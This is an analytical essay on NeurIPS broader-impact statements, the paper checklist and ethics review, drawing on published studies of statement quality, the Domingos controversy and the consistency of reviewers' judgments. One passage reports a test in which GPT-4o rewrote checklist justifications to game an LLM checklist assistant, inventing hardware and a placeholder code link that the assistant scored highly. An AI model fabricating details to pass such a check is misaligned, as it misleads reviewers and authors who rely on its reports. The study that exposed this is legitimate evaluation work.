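Submissions to NeurIPS have since passed 21,000 a year. At the 2020 average, writing that many impact statements would take about 30,000 hours. But authors now have to answer one checklist question on the subject, with a sentence or two of justification. If that takes ten minutes, the total is about 3,500 hours, far less than in 2020 even though there are more than twice as many papers. Authors who add a full discussion to the paper spend longer. The other 15 questions take time too, but most are about things the authors have already done, such as running experiments or choosing a licence.

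The conference's growth matters much more to the people who have to read the answers than to individual authors, whose task gets no heavier.

AI tools have weakened both parts of the objection. A language model can draft a competent impact paragraph from an abstract in seconds, in good English, with the usual remarks on bias, privacy and misuse. It can also suggest harms that a theorist has never heard of and find papers about them. Do and colleagues wanted brainstorming tools that took less time and effort than the existing sets of cards, which none of their interviewees used. Researchers can now get something close to that by questioning a model about an early plan, though they still have to decide which suggestions are plausible.

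The same tools make it possible to comply without thinking. In 2020, even a careless author had to spend a few minutes on the subject, unless they copied the stock sentence. An author who saves the half hour by pasting in a generated paragraph misses the reflection, which was the benefit most likely to remain if nobody read the statement. Hullman's proposal has the same weakness, because a model can also supply the citations.

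NeurIPS could respond by asking authors about their project instead of its future effects. Do and colleagues suggested that conferences accept reports of how researchers changed or cancelled a project after discovering an effect they had not expected. In a shorter version, authors would say which risk they considered and what they did differently because of it, without having to forecast social change. This would be harder to write from the abstract alone, and authors who had done nothing differently would have to say so or make something up. It would also take more than ten minutes, and some researchers would call it a burden.

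## The objection that the statements are performative

Critics called the 2020 statements performative, meaning that people wrote them to be seen complying. They suspected that many authors had followed the rule without thinking about harm, much like someone who pastes in a generated paragraph. The critics came from two camps that wanted opposite things.

Sceptics of the rule expected busy researchers to write short, safe statements with little content, in which case NeurIPS might as well drop the requirement. Critics who wanted stronger measures worried more that the statements would make the field look careful even if its research didn't change, and that this could help it resist outside rules. This is often called ethics washing. On this view, even an excellent statement can do harm, because a thoughtful page on the dangers of face recognition makes the researchers look responsible without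 stopping anyone from using the system.

Reading the statements is a good way to test the sceptics' complaint but a poor way to test the charge of ethics washing, which depends on who felt reassured and what they then failed to do. Ashurst and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared the published statements with the six risks that Prunkl and colleagues had listed. They found evidence of poor quality and trivialised ethics, but they could learn little from the texts about risks such as resentment or a split in the research community.

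### How much authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues extracted the broader-impact section from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, but a few very long statements, above all the one for GPT-3, raised it above the median of 138. Most statements were shorter than the 191-word example NeurIPS had pointed authors to. A sceptic can call this minimal compliance, but authors had little other guidance, and it was reasonable to treat the example as a guide to what NeurIPS wanted.

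To find the opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt. They sorted the other 361 statements, almost a fifth of the total, by hand and counted 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

Some of the short statements were hard to classify. A few authors implied that the section didn't apply to them and then mentioned practical applications. Ashurst and colleagues considered 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. These decisions made little difference, since the share of opt-outs could only have ranged from 7% with none of the 74 counted to 11% with all of them. The 60-word rule could matter more, because a 70-word explanation of why a paper has no consequences counts as a real attempt. The share of authors who avoided the subject was therefore probably higher than 10%.

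| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All subjects | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization made up 17% of the papers but more than 40% of the opt-outs. Many authors in these areas were using an exemption meant for them, and someone who has proved that an algorithm converges may sincerely foresee no consequences for society. The opt-outs are therefore weak evidence that authors treated the requirement as a formality.

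The statement lengths in applied fields are more worrying. Statements in health papers averaged 265 words, but those in the 96 computer vision papers averaged 166, slightly below the conference mean. Face recognition and much automated surveillance depend on computer vision, so researchers in that field had at least as much to explain as anyone else. The word "surveillance" appeared only 79 times across all the statements, so at most about 4% of papers used it. A short statement can be good, but 166 words leave little room to explain who might use a system, where it fails and what to do about it.

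These figures cover only accepted papers, about a fifth of those submitted, and probably give too favorable a picture of authors as a whole. Most statements in submitted papers were only around 100 words long, well below the median for accepted papers. Successful authors may have written fuller statements from the start or expanded them after acceptance.

### Benefits, harms and closing caveats

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors discussed harms as readily as benefits. They took synonyms of "positive" and "negative" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted how often each set appeared, leaving out negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times on average, and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. A fifth of the statements contained no negative terms.

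They described this method as a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the count misses it. The counted words also have technical uses, as in "false positive". An author who describes three harms in neutral language scores lower than one who repeats the word "negative" four times. The result is credible evidence that authors leaned towards benefits, but it doesn't reliably measure how far.

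Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos used a slower method, thematic analysis, on a sample of 300 statements. In this method, researchers read each text, label what its author is doing or discussing, and group the labels into themes. Some themes concerned how authors wrote about consequences, including whether they were specific and how certain they sounded. Others covered the kinds of impact authors mentioned and their recommendations for preventing harm. One statement could contain several themes, so the themes' shares do not add up to 100%.

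Efficiency was a theme in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings) and the environment each appeared in 10%. Only 6% dealt with labour, although Hecht and colleagues had used lost jobs as a leading example when they proposed such discussions.

These shares fit the sceptics' complaint fairly well. Authors would have mentioned that a method needs less computing power anyway, because it is a selling point. Bias, privacy and robustness were already familiar topics in machine learning, while unemployment was a subject for economists. Authors could therefore write a sentence about any of the first three from memory, and most had to if they spent under two hours on the task. However, the shares measure only whether authors raised a topic. The 19% who mentioned privacy could include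 both someone who carefully explained how an attacker might recover a person's medical records and someone who remarked in passing that privacy is important.

Nanayakkara and her colleagues also noticed how some authors avoided discussing harm. Some left it out, some declared that their work had no negative consequences, and some described the benefits and then added a brief caveat at the end. For the depression detector, such a caveat might warn that the model, like any technology, could be misused. That warning would be true of almost any paper in the proceedings. A bare denial is even less useful, because readers can't tell whether the authors considered the question carefully or refused to think about it.

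Ashurst and colleagues quote some very thin statements. One group anticipated no impacts or ethical issues that were not "well understood by now", but did not say which issues those were. Another wrote that its method "brings risk" and did not elaborate. The GPT-3 team, by contrast, discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. But OpenAI had been publishing on misuse since GPT-2 and would probably have written much of this without the NeurIPS rule.

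Applied researchers who had never written about broader impacts are a better test of the rule. Boyarskaya and colleagues found some good statements, but nobody has counted them. The sceptics were wrong if they expected most authors to write nothing, but they seem to have been right that many would write little of use to a reader.

Neither study measured how often authors copied one another's sentences, which would be the most direct test for boilerplate. Ashurst and colleagues noticed that some authors had followed the four prompts in the NeurIPS template very closely. They published their dataset, so anyone with text-matching software could look for shared wording.

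### Did the statements reassure anyone?

If companies used the statements for public relations, one might expect theirs to be fuller than other people's. Google researchers appeared on 13% of the conference's papers, and about a third of all papers had both company and university authors. When all the authors worked at companies, they opted out on 7% of papers, compared with 11% when all worked at universities. But the 7% is only eight papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

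Statements averaged 182 words when all the authors were at American institutions and 135 when all were at Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that American technology companies tend to follow their own ethics codes, so their researchers might write more, either in good faith or as ethics washing. Authors in China were also more likely to be writing in a second language. Readers can't tell from the length of a statement which explanation is right, and a company could publish the same paragraph whether or not it was sincere.

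NeurIPS's own conduct is better evidence, but it is mixed. The statements didn't prevent stronger measures, since the conference introduced an ethics review in the same year and a Code of Ethics in 2023. But when NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate statement, it said the new checklist had consolidated the 2020 effort. Critics of ethics washing had feared this kind of claim, in which an organisation presents asking less of its members as progress.

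*Atomist or Holist?* partially defends impact statements. It lists many faults in them, including a lack of purpose, pressure from institutions, and biases in authors and referees, but still presents them as a positive step because they acknowledge that people who design AI have a responsibility to society. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to abolish the statements, but a critic who wants tougher measures could agree that acknowledgement is a step and still ask what NeurIPS plans to do next.

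Researchers could test whether impact statements reassure readers by giving policymakers or journalists the same paper with no statement, a thin one or a searching one, and asking how safe they thought the technology was. If the thin statement made readers think the technology was safer, the critics would have a strong case against boilerplate. Nobody seems to have tried this on NeurIPS papers.

### "Yes", "no" and "N/A" in 2026

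The NeurIPS checklist made empty answers easier to see, because authors now have to choose a label and justify it. Several papers posted online with a completed checklist show how authors answer question 10, on broader impacts.

Guo and Henao (2026) gave the most complete answer in *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which presents a model that learns from gene activity in individual cells. They answered "yes" and directed readers to the introduction, the discussion and a detailed impact statement in an appendix. A reader can check this answer, although NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to read appendices.

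Two other groups also answered "yes", with weaker justifications. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) names two benefits, more reliable language models for scientific research and for solving complex problems, but mentions "potential negative impacts" without naming one. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (June 2025) justifies its "yes" by stating that it includes an impact statement and that the mostly theoretical work raised no societal or ethical concern. A "yes" is supposed to mean that the researchers discussed both benefits and harms, but this justification repeats the bare denial of 2020.

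The "no" answers were more candid. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) proposed a better way to test a hypothesis while data are still arriving. They wrote that they had briefly mentioned a benefit, discouraging researchers from hunting through data for a publishable result, but had not addressed any negative impacts. They didn't explain why, although the template asks for an explanation. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of how models represent images, gave a reason for its "no". The researchers called the work foundational and diagnostic, and pointed out that they had not deployed an application or released anything with a high risk of misuse.

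In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the hidden preference for simple solutions that neural networks pick up in training. They answered "N/A" to question 10. The template defines that answer as meaning that the work has no societal impact, but they named practical benefits and conceded that their method could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", none of them specific to their work. By the template's definition, they should have answered "no".

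NeurIPS is partly to blame for this confusion, because its general instructions, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), let the same label mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the relevant information isn't available. Counting labels would therefore be a misleading way to measure engagement. The count would record the diffusion paper as having discussed harms and Rudoler and colleagues as having claimed no impact, although Rudoler and colleagues told readers more about the risks.

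Six papers show that all these kinds of answer exist, but not how common they are. The best evidence on accuracy covers the checklist as a whole. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) took 15 NeurIPS papers, selected closed-ended checklist questions that the authors had answered "yes", and worked out the correct answers themselves. They found that 86.6% of the 119 answers were right. But most of the questions are about things like error bars and licences, so the result doesn't show how often authors answered the impact question correctly. Even a correct "yes" to that question wouldn't mean that the discussion was good.

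Boilerplate would be much easier to measure at ICML. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and should discuss them thoughtfully. But no one appears to have published a count of how many authors used ICML's stock sentence instead. The statements are in a separate section with a predictable heading, and the sentence has fixed wording, so a researcher could probably count them in an afternoon. Breaking the count down by subject would make it more useful, because a stock sentence is much worse in a paper on face recognition than in one on matrix algebra.

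### A language model as checklist assistant

At NeurIPS 2024, authors could ask a language model to check their checklist answers before they submitted a paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. For each of the 15 checklist questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the question, and the authors' answer and justification, then returned comments and a score. Only the authors, not the reviewers, saw the results.

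Authors volunteered 234 submissions, including repeat versions of some papers. The assistant rated every submission "needs improvement" on at least eight questions, and more than half on 12 or more. Ratings that fail almost everyone can't separate careless authors from careful ones. Of the 63 people who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something, though they had expected more of it beforehand. In 52 written comments about problems, 20 authors complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. One author said the model had treated a thought experiment as a real one.

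The changes that authors planned are more informative than their satisfaction. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned improving the checklist justifications with more detail or references to sections of the paper, while only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. The most common effect was therefore improving the completed checklist. This helps readers find the relevant passages, but it is also what critics of performative ethics would have predicted.

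Authors submitted the same paper twice on 40 occasions. In 22 of these pairs they changed at least one answer, and three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "NA" to "yes". These three may have added a discussion, noticed that the paper already had one, or just picked a different label. Over half of the rewritten justifications were more than twice as long as the originals. Goldberg and colleagues took the revisions as a sign that the assistant had helped some authors improve their papers, but acknowledged that, without a comparison group, they couldn't prove it had caused the changes.

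Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could cheat. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, with three attempts per paper and no changes to the paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some rewrites, GPT-4o made up hardware that did not appear in the paper and a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

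Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a 2026 version of the assistant would probably make fewer mistakes. It could also open a link to check whether the code exists. But authors have the better models too, and question 10 is especially easy to game because an answer needs only a plausible paragraph about benefits and harms. Even without cheating, GPT-4 was unreliable on ethics. When Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same paper, its scores on the Code of Ethics question, unlike those on any other question, varied about as much as they did between papers.

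GPT-4 disagreed with three-quarters of the wrong "yes" answers in Liu and Shah's sample, but it also made about 16 mistakes. If it had flagged every answer it disagreed with, roughly half of the flags would have been justified. An ethics reviewer could use the flags to decide which papers to open first, provided that nobody rejected a paper because of them.

### Was 2020 a fair test?

Ashurst and colleagues warned against judging impact statements by a single year. Good examples, clear guidance and suitable incentives take time to develop, and in 2020 authors had none of these. NeurIPS required a statement but set no standard of quality, so the easiest course was to write very little. Authors also interpreted the question differently. Some wrote only about effects on their own technical field, and one group considered only about the next six months. Some weak statements may therefore have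 come from confusion rather than indifference.

This is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as the best such a rule could achieve, but it is not evidence that later statements would have been better. Authors who knew from experience that NeurIPS had rejected nobody over an impact section might have written less the next time. Clearer guidance would have helped the confused authors, but probably not those who understood the question and didn't want to answer it.

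The argument for patience also gets weaker over time. NeurIPS authors have now completed checklists for six years, with more detailed guidance than in 2020, and the answers collected here still include bare denials and unnamed harms. Ashurst and colleagues urged others to keep monitoring how authors responded, but expected this to be harder once the discussion could be anywhere in a paper. ICML's separate statements are easier to compare directly, since the conference has required them for more than one year. If a comparison of statements on similar subjects from 2024 and 2025 showed that the later ones named more specific harms, the argument for patience would be much stronger.

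### What changed research would look like

The rule's supporters hoped that authors would change their research, and better statements alone would not show that they had. Better evidence would be a team testing its face-recognition model on more groups of people after realising whom it could misidentify, dropping a dataset collected without consent, or releasing its weights only to approved users. An outsider can check whether a team did any of these things, but not always why.

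Researchers could look for such effects by comparing computer-vision papers at NeurIPS with similar papers at the main computer-vision conferences, which still had no ethics review at the end of 2022. If the share of papers reporting errors for separate groups rose faster at NeurIPS after 2020, the requirement might have contributed. The comparison would be far from perfect, because many researchers publish at both kinds of conference and concern about biased face recognition was growing everywhere. The randomized trial that a commenter on Hullman's post proposed would deal with these problems much better, but NeurIPS would have to exempt half its authors.

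The largest effect of the rule requiring statements could be missing from published papers, because a researcher who abandons a harmful idea never submits a paper on it. One adviser interviewed by Do and colleagues turned down a student's idea because of its possible uses, though apparently not because of a conference rule. To find similar cases that the rule did cause, someone would have to ask researchers about projects they had dropped or redesigned, and check the answers against dated proposals, emails or code. Even ten well-documented cases would be better evidence of whether the statements worked than another count of the words in them.

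## The objection that the measures threaten open inquiry

A rule that keeps researchers from submitting harmful work can also keep them from submitting good work that somebody might find offensive. Critics concerned about open inquiry worried less about the broader-impact statement than about the separate ethics review of flagged papers. In 2020, NeurIPS rejected no papers over a poor statement, but it did reject some after ethics review.

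### Domingos's protest

Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science at the University of Washington, was the best-known critic. In December 2020 he wrote on Twitter that it was alarming for NeurIPS to reject papers because of ethics reviews. According to GeekWire, he asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" He also asked when scientific conferences had started policing the perceived ethics of technical papers.

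Domingos expanded on this in two articles. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he attacked the clause that let NeurIPS reject work for creating or reinforcing unfair bias. He argued that a learning algorithm is a formula that contains nothing about race or gender, and that "debiasing" it means adding a bias towards favoured groups. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he called the rules "ideological litmus tests". He also overstated the requirement, complaining that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on social goods and evils, when one sentence copied from the FAQ was enough for such a paper.

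People who dislike Domingos's politics can still accept much of the objection. Volunteer ethics reviewers may well share a political outlook, and a group that agrees about most things can mistake its opinions for ethics. Experts also misread papers that make them angry. In 2019 at least two prominent researchers condemned a NeurIPS paper that predicted the political leanings of news outlets from the photographs those outlets published, because they thought it guessed people's politics from their faces. They backed down once somebody explained the mistake, but an anonymous reviewer who misreads a paper this way may never find out.

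Reviewers also have a lot of room to interpret the phrase "unfair bias". In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman replied to Domingos that a formula such as ax + b gives biased results if x is biased, but agreed that bias depends on the setting and that attempts to remove it can make things worse. A commenter added that researchers have proved some definitions of fairness mutually incompatible.

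Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a program is fair. Suppose a program predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and that 500 of every 1,000 people in group A reoffend, but only 200 of every 1,000 in group B. In each group, the program identifies 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it labels dangerous do reoffend. By those measures it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly labels 100 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 20%, and only 40 of the 800 in group B, or 5%.

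Domingos also argued that attacks on prominent researchers frighten everyone else, particularly junior researchers. An extra risk of rejection can be enough to steer a doctoral student toward another topic, even if the student thinks rejection is unlikely. This could discourage research that protects people. If the group with the depression detector wrote a paper showing how easily an insurer could screen strangers, that demonstration would make the paper useful as a warning but also make it look dangerous.

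### The replies

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in qualitative work. "Qualitative methods have rigor," Chowdhury wrote. That claim is a good answer to anyone who thinks ethical judgement is just opinion, and it is partly testable, because trained reviewers using rigorous methods should usually reach the same verdict on the same paper.

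The leaders of Domingos's former department wrote that potential for harm doesn't necessarily cancel the value of a line of research, but that nobody should be excused from considering that potential. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of research was "absolutely essential", but found it hard to argue with what Domingos said about online attacks.

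By then the quarrel had turned personal. Domingos reported that an opponent had published a list of people who had merely followed him or liked one of his tweets. The opponent later apologised publicly. Domingos's former department objected to his language, including the word "deranged", and NeurIPS posted a warning that it would not tolerate statements contrary to its mission and code of conduct.

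At the end of the month Domingos, Scott Aaronson, Judea Pearl and other academics wrote *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020), condemning boycotts, public shaming and attempts to get researchers fired. According to *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*, the letter had 50 academic signatories when they sent it on 8 January. They did not mention ethics review. The pressure they described came largely from other researchers, and NeurIPS could have abolished ethics review without reducing that pressure. A confidential review might even help, since people worried about a paper could raise their concerns there instead of on Twitter.

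### How ethics review works

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes three ways to run an ethics review. A conference can assign it to the ordinary reviewers, to the senior researchers who supervise them, or to a separate committee that reads flagged papers. NeurIPS uses a separate committee, so only committee members need thorough training in the guidelines, but the ordinary reviewers still decide which papers the committee sees.

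*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how a paper is sent for ethics review. If the depression-detector group submitted its paper, a technical reviewer uneasy about the social-media posts would tick a box on the review form and could choose an area of concern, such as privacy. An algorithm would then assign two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. They would write their own reviews and join the discussion of the paper, and the group could reply.

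In its guidance for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS asks whether the flagged concern is valid, whether there are others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. Reviewers may conclude that there is no problem, and a paper doesn't have to resolve a risk completely. Reviewers might advise the depression group to explain how the users consented, or to restrict access to the model.

The area chair, who supervises the paper's reviewers, then weighs this advice along with the technical reviews. In most cases nobody checks whether the authors followed the advice. For the most serious concerns, the program chairs and ethics chairs decide together and can reject the paper or make acceptance conditional on specific changes.

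The 2026 process is still advisory. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the main programme committee is the sole decision-maker and that rejection is reserved for rare, gross violations of the Code of Ethics. NeurIPS also says that in past cases it gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It keeps flags confidential and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. This should reduce the fear of public shaming, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the reviews are fair.

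### The record since 2020

The table covers the main track, which receives most of the papers. In 2020 the organisers reported only how many papers went through ethics review, and reviewers may have flagged others that did not.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
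| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | Not reported | Not reported |

The 2020 figures come from the organisers' report, quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The 22 ethics reviewers considered only papers with strong technical reviews. The four rejected papers would therefore probably have been accepted without the ethics review, and Domingos was right that NeurIPS had turned down good technical work on ethical grounds. (Liu and colleagues wrote that this became possible only in 2021, but the organisers reported these four rejections for 2020.) Still, NeurIPS rejected only four of 9,467 submissions this way, or about one in 2,400.

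The organisers did not explain the four decisions, so nobody outside the process can tell whether, for example, the papers used stolen medical records or reached an unpopular conclusion. The post's author thought the decisions might have been legitimate, for instance if researchers had violated professional ethics, but saw "a fine line" between that and rejecting papers because of their outcome or the questions they ask.

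In 2021 NeurIPS began sending every flagged paper to ethics review, including papers with poor technical scores. Bengio and colleagues described the process as educational, and only one main-track paper was rejected because of it. The chairs rejected it because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. All eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted. The separate datasets and benchmarks track had ten flagged papers, of which one was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

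The figures for 2022 are inconsistent. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. NeurIPS (2023) later gave the totals as 362 and 112, without explaining the change. The main-track flag rate was therefore either 4.0% or 3.5%. Of the 419 papers in the earlier count, 103 had no apparent ethical problem. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers in the datasets track, but did not report what the track's chairs decided.

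The 2023 retrospective also miscalculates the share of main-track flags that concerned discrimination, bias or fairness. It gives 33.7%, which is 122 papers divided by the previous year's total of 362. Dividing by the correct total of 395 gives 30.9%. The count rose from 47 papers in 2022 to 122 in 2023. Part of the rise probably came from a change in the form, since reviewers had to name an area in 2023, whereas 80 of the 2022 papers had none. But discrimination, bias and fairness, the subject that most worried Domingos, became the most common reason for a flag.

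NeurIPS does not seem to have published comparable counts since. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances, but nothing about ethics review. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 papers. Confidentiality does not justify withholding the totals, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether rejections on ethical grounds are still rare.

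More is public about ICLR, which releases all its submissions and reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found that flagged papers at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. With flags now this common, it matters a good deal whether reviewers use them consistently.

### Would another committee have flagged the same papers?

NeurIPS incidentally tested this in 2021, when its program chairs gave a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees, mainly to measure how consistently they accepted papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) also reported the ethics flags on the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

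| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6%, but almost all of these were papers that neither committee had flagged. If each committee had chosen its flagged papers at random, the two would still have agreed on most papers.

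Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, giving 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the committees had flagged papers at random at the same rates, the probability that both would flag a given paper would be 23/882 × 22/882, or about 0.07%, and the probability that neither would flag it would be 859/882 × 860/882, or about 94.96%. Chance agreement is therefore 95.03%, and kappa is (95.58 − 95.03) / (100 − 95.03), or about 0.11, which means the committees achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement over chance.

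The flags overlapped more than chance would predict. Random flagging would have produced 0.6 shared papers on average, and three or more less than 2% of the time. But the kappa estimate is rough because there were so few flags. One shared paper would have given a kappa of 0.02, and six would have given 0.25. Kappa also tends to be low for rare events, because a few disagreements outweigh hundreds of cases where agreement is easy.

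The committees were less consistent in flagging papers than in deciding which to accept, and even those decisions were not very reliable. On the 764 papers that authors did not withdraw, the decisions to accept or reject had a kappa of about 0.31. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again.

The ethics reviewers did better. Bengio and colleagues reported that for 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue, and that the two reviewers disagreed on 42% of those. This means that both found an issue in about 39% of papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on about 26%. They disagreed more often, on about 35% of papers, about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

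| Judgment in 2021 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two committees: flag the paper? | 96% | 0.11 |
| Two committees: accept the paper? | 73% | 0.31 |
| Two ethics reviewers: is there an issue? | 74% | 0.49 |
| Two ethics reviewers: did the authors acknowledge it? | 65% | 0.23 |

These results partly support Chowdhury. The ethics reviewers, who were recruited for their expertise, agreed fairly well on whether a paper had a problem, while ordinary reviewers agreed little on which papers to send them. However, the ethics reviewers took part in the same discussion and may have influenced each other. Their agreement also doesn't rule out ideological bias, because reviewers with the same politics would agree too.

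The weak point was the tick box that reviewers used to flag papers for ethical concerns. Bengio and colleagues found that 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Some reviewers had flagged papers just because the results were badly presented, and others had reported plagiarism, which was supposed to go to the program chairs. Reviewers also missed papers on generating faces and papers that used withdrawn datasets, which the chairs found late by searching for keywords. According to Luccioni and colleagues, more than 112 main-track papers in 2022 had a flag with no explanation, and people were still asking whether ethical concerns alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. Critics who called the standards vague were right about those years. The 2023 Code of Ethics may have helped, but nobody seems to have published a second test with two committees.

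An inconsistent ethics flag does little harm if it leads only to advice, but it would do much more if it carried over to later submissions. Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a rejected paper to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess the concern. This would stop authors from escaping a valid objection by changing conferences, but it would also let one reviewer's mistake affect a paper at both conferences. It would be fairer to pass on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

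### Did flags make rejection more likely?

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the general rate, it would have accepted about 68 of the 265 flagged papers instead of about 42. The official count is one rejection on ethical grounds, but a critic could suspect that some 25 other papers were rejected because reviewers lowered their scores over a flag and gave technical reasons.

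The difference in acceptance rates doesn't show that ethics flags caused rejections. Some reviewers flagged papers because they were poor or plagiarised, and those papers would have failed anyway. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of submissions overall, perhaps because of bad technical reviews. A flag could still have swayed a few borderline decisions, since a reviewer may trust a paper less after reading that its authors mistreated their data workers.

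The 2021 experiment allows a better test, because in 39 cases one committee flagged a paper and the other did not. If the committees that flagged these papers accepted them much less often than the other committees did, the flags might have counted against the papers. The test would still be weak, since a severe reviewer may be more likely both to flag a paper and to score it badly. Only the organisers have all the data, and they do not appear to have published this comparison. In at least one case that Nishi and colleagues examined at ICLR, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave a higher score than the reviewers who raised no ethical concern.

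### What ethics reviewers ask authors to change

Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews from 2021 and found that about two-thirds recommended additions, such as a discussion of misuse or more detail about the data. Only six recommended removing anything. If ethics reviewers were suppressing research, one would expect more requests to remove material.

One of the six is a fairly good example of what Domingos feared. An ethics reviewer recommended removing or replacing experiments on predicting whether people were attractive, because attractiveness was not "a question devoid of politics". That is a poor reason, since it would also exclude much research on voting or policing, though there may be good reasons to avoid such experiments. Another case concerned a dataset its creators had withdrawn, and a third concerned unnecessary references to gender. Authors could drop these with little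 effect on their findings.

Several ethics reviewers were lenient about dangers that affected a whole field. One acknowledged that people could misuse image generators but did not think this should prevent acceptance. Another thought that a single group of authors should not have to answer for widely used but questionable datasets.

This sample favours NeurIPS because it includes every accepted paper that went through ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews are private and could contain the harshest demands. In the public reviews, ethics reviewers mostly wanted authors to write more, which is a burden but not censorship.

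### Papers that nobody submits

None of these counts can detect self-censorship, because a conference that frightened everyone into silence would have a perfect record of rejecting nobody.

Nishi and colleagues studied researchers who did submit, tracing 446 flagged ICLR papers that authors had resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. In 217 the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. So 83% of the papers kept essentially the same methods and procedures. This is discouraging for anyone who wants ethics review to improve research, but it is also evidence against the fear that a flag ends a project.

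The same study does not show that this fear is unfounded, however. Nishi and colleagues found resubmissions for only 446 of the 1,857 flagged papers that could have been resubmitted. The other 1,411 probably include papers whose resubmissions they missed and recent papers not yet revised, but researchers may have abandoned some of them. One researcher they interviewed had cut a contested part of a paper "out completely" and complained that reviewers had great power over which stories people see. But the researcher considered several of the criticisms fair and blamed computer scientists' narrow interests rather than their politics.

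For most authors, the formal risk is too small to explain much self-censorship. In 2021, even a flagged main-track paper had only a one-in-265 chance of an official ethical rejection. But people respond to the risk they imagine, and a student who has watched a professor denounced on Twitter may fear rejection without checking how rare it is. Losing a paper is also more harmful to a student than to a professor. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of computer-security conferences, one chair described an ethical rejection as a learning experience, but a student who needs the publication to get a job may disagree.

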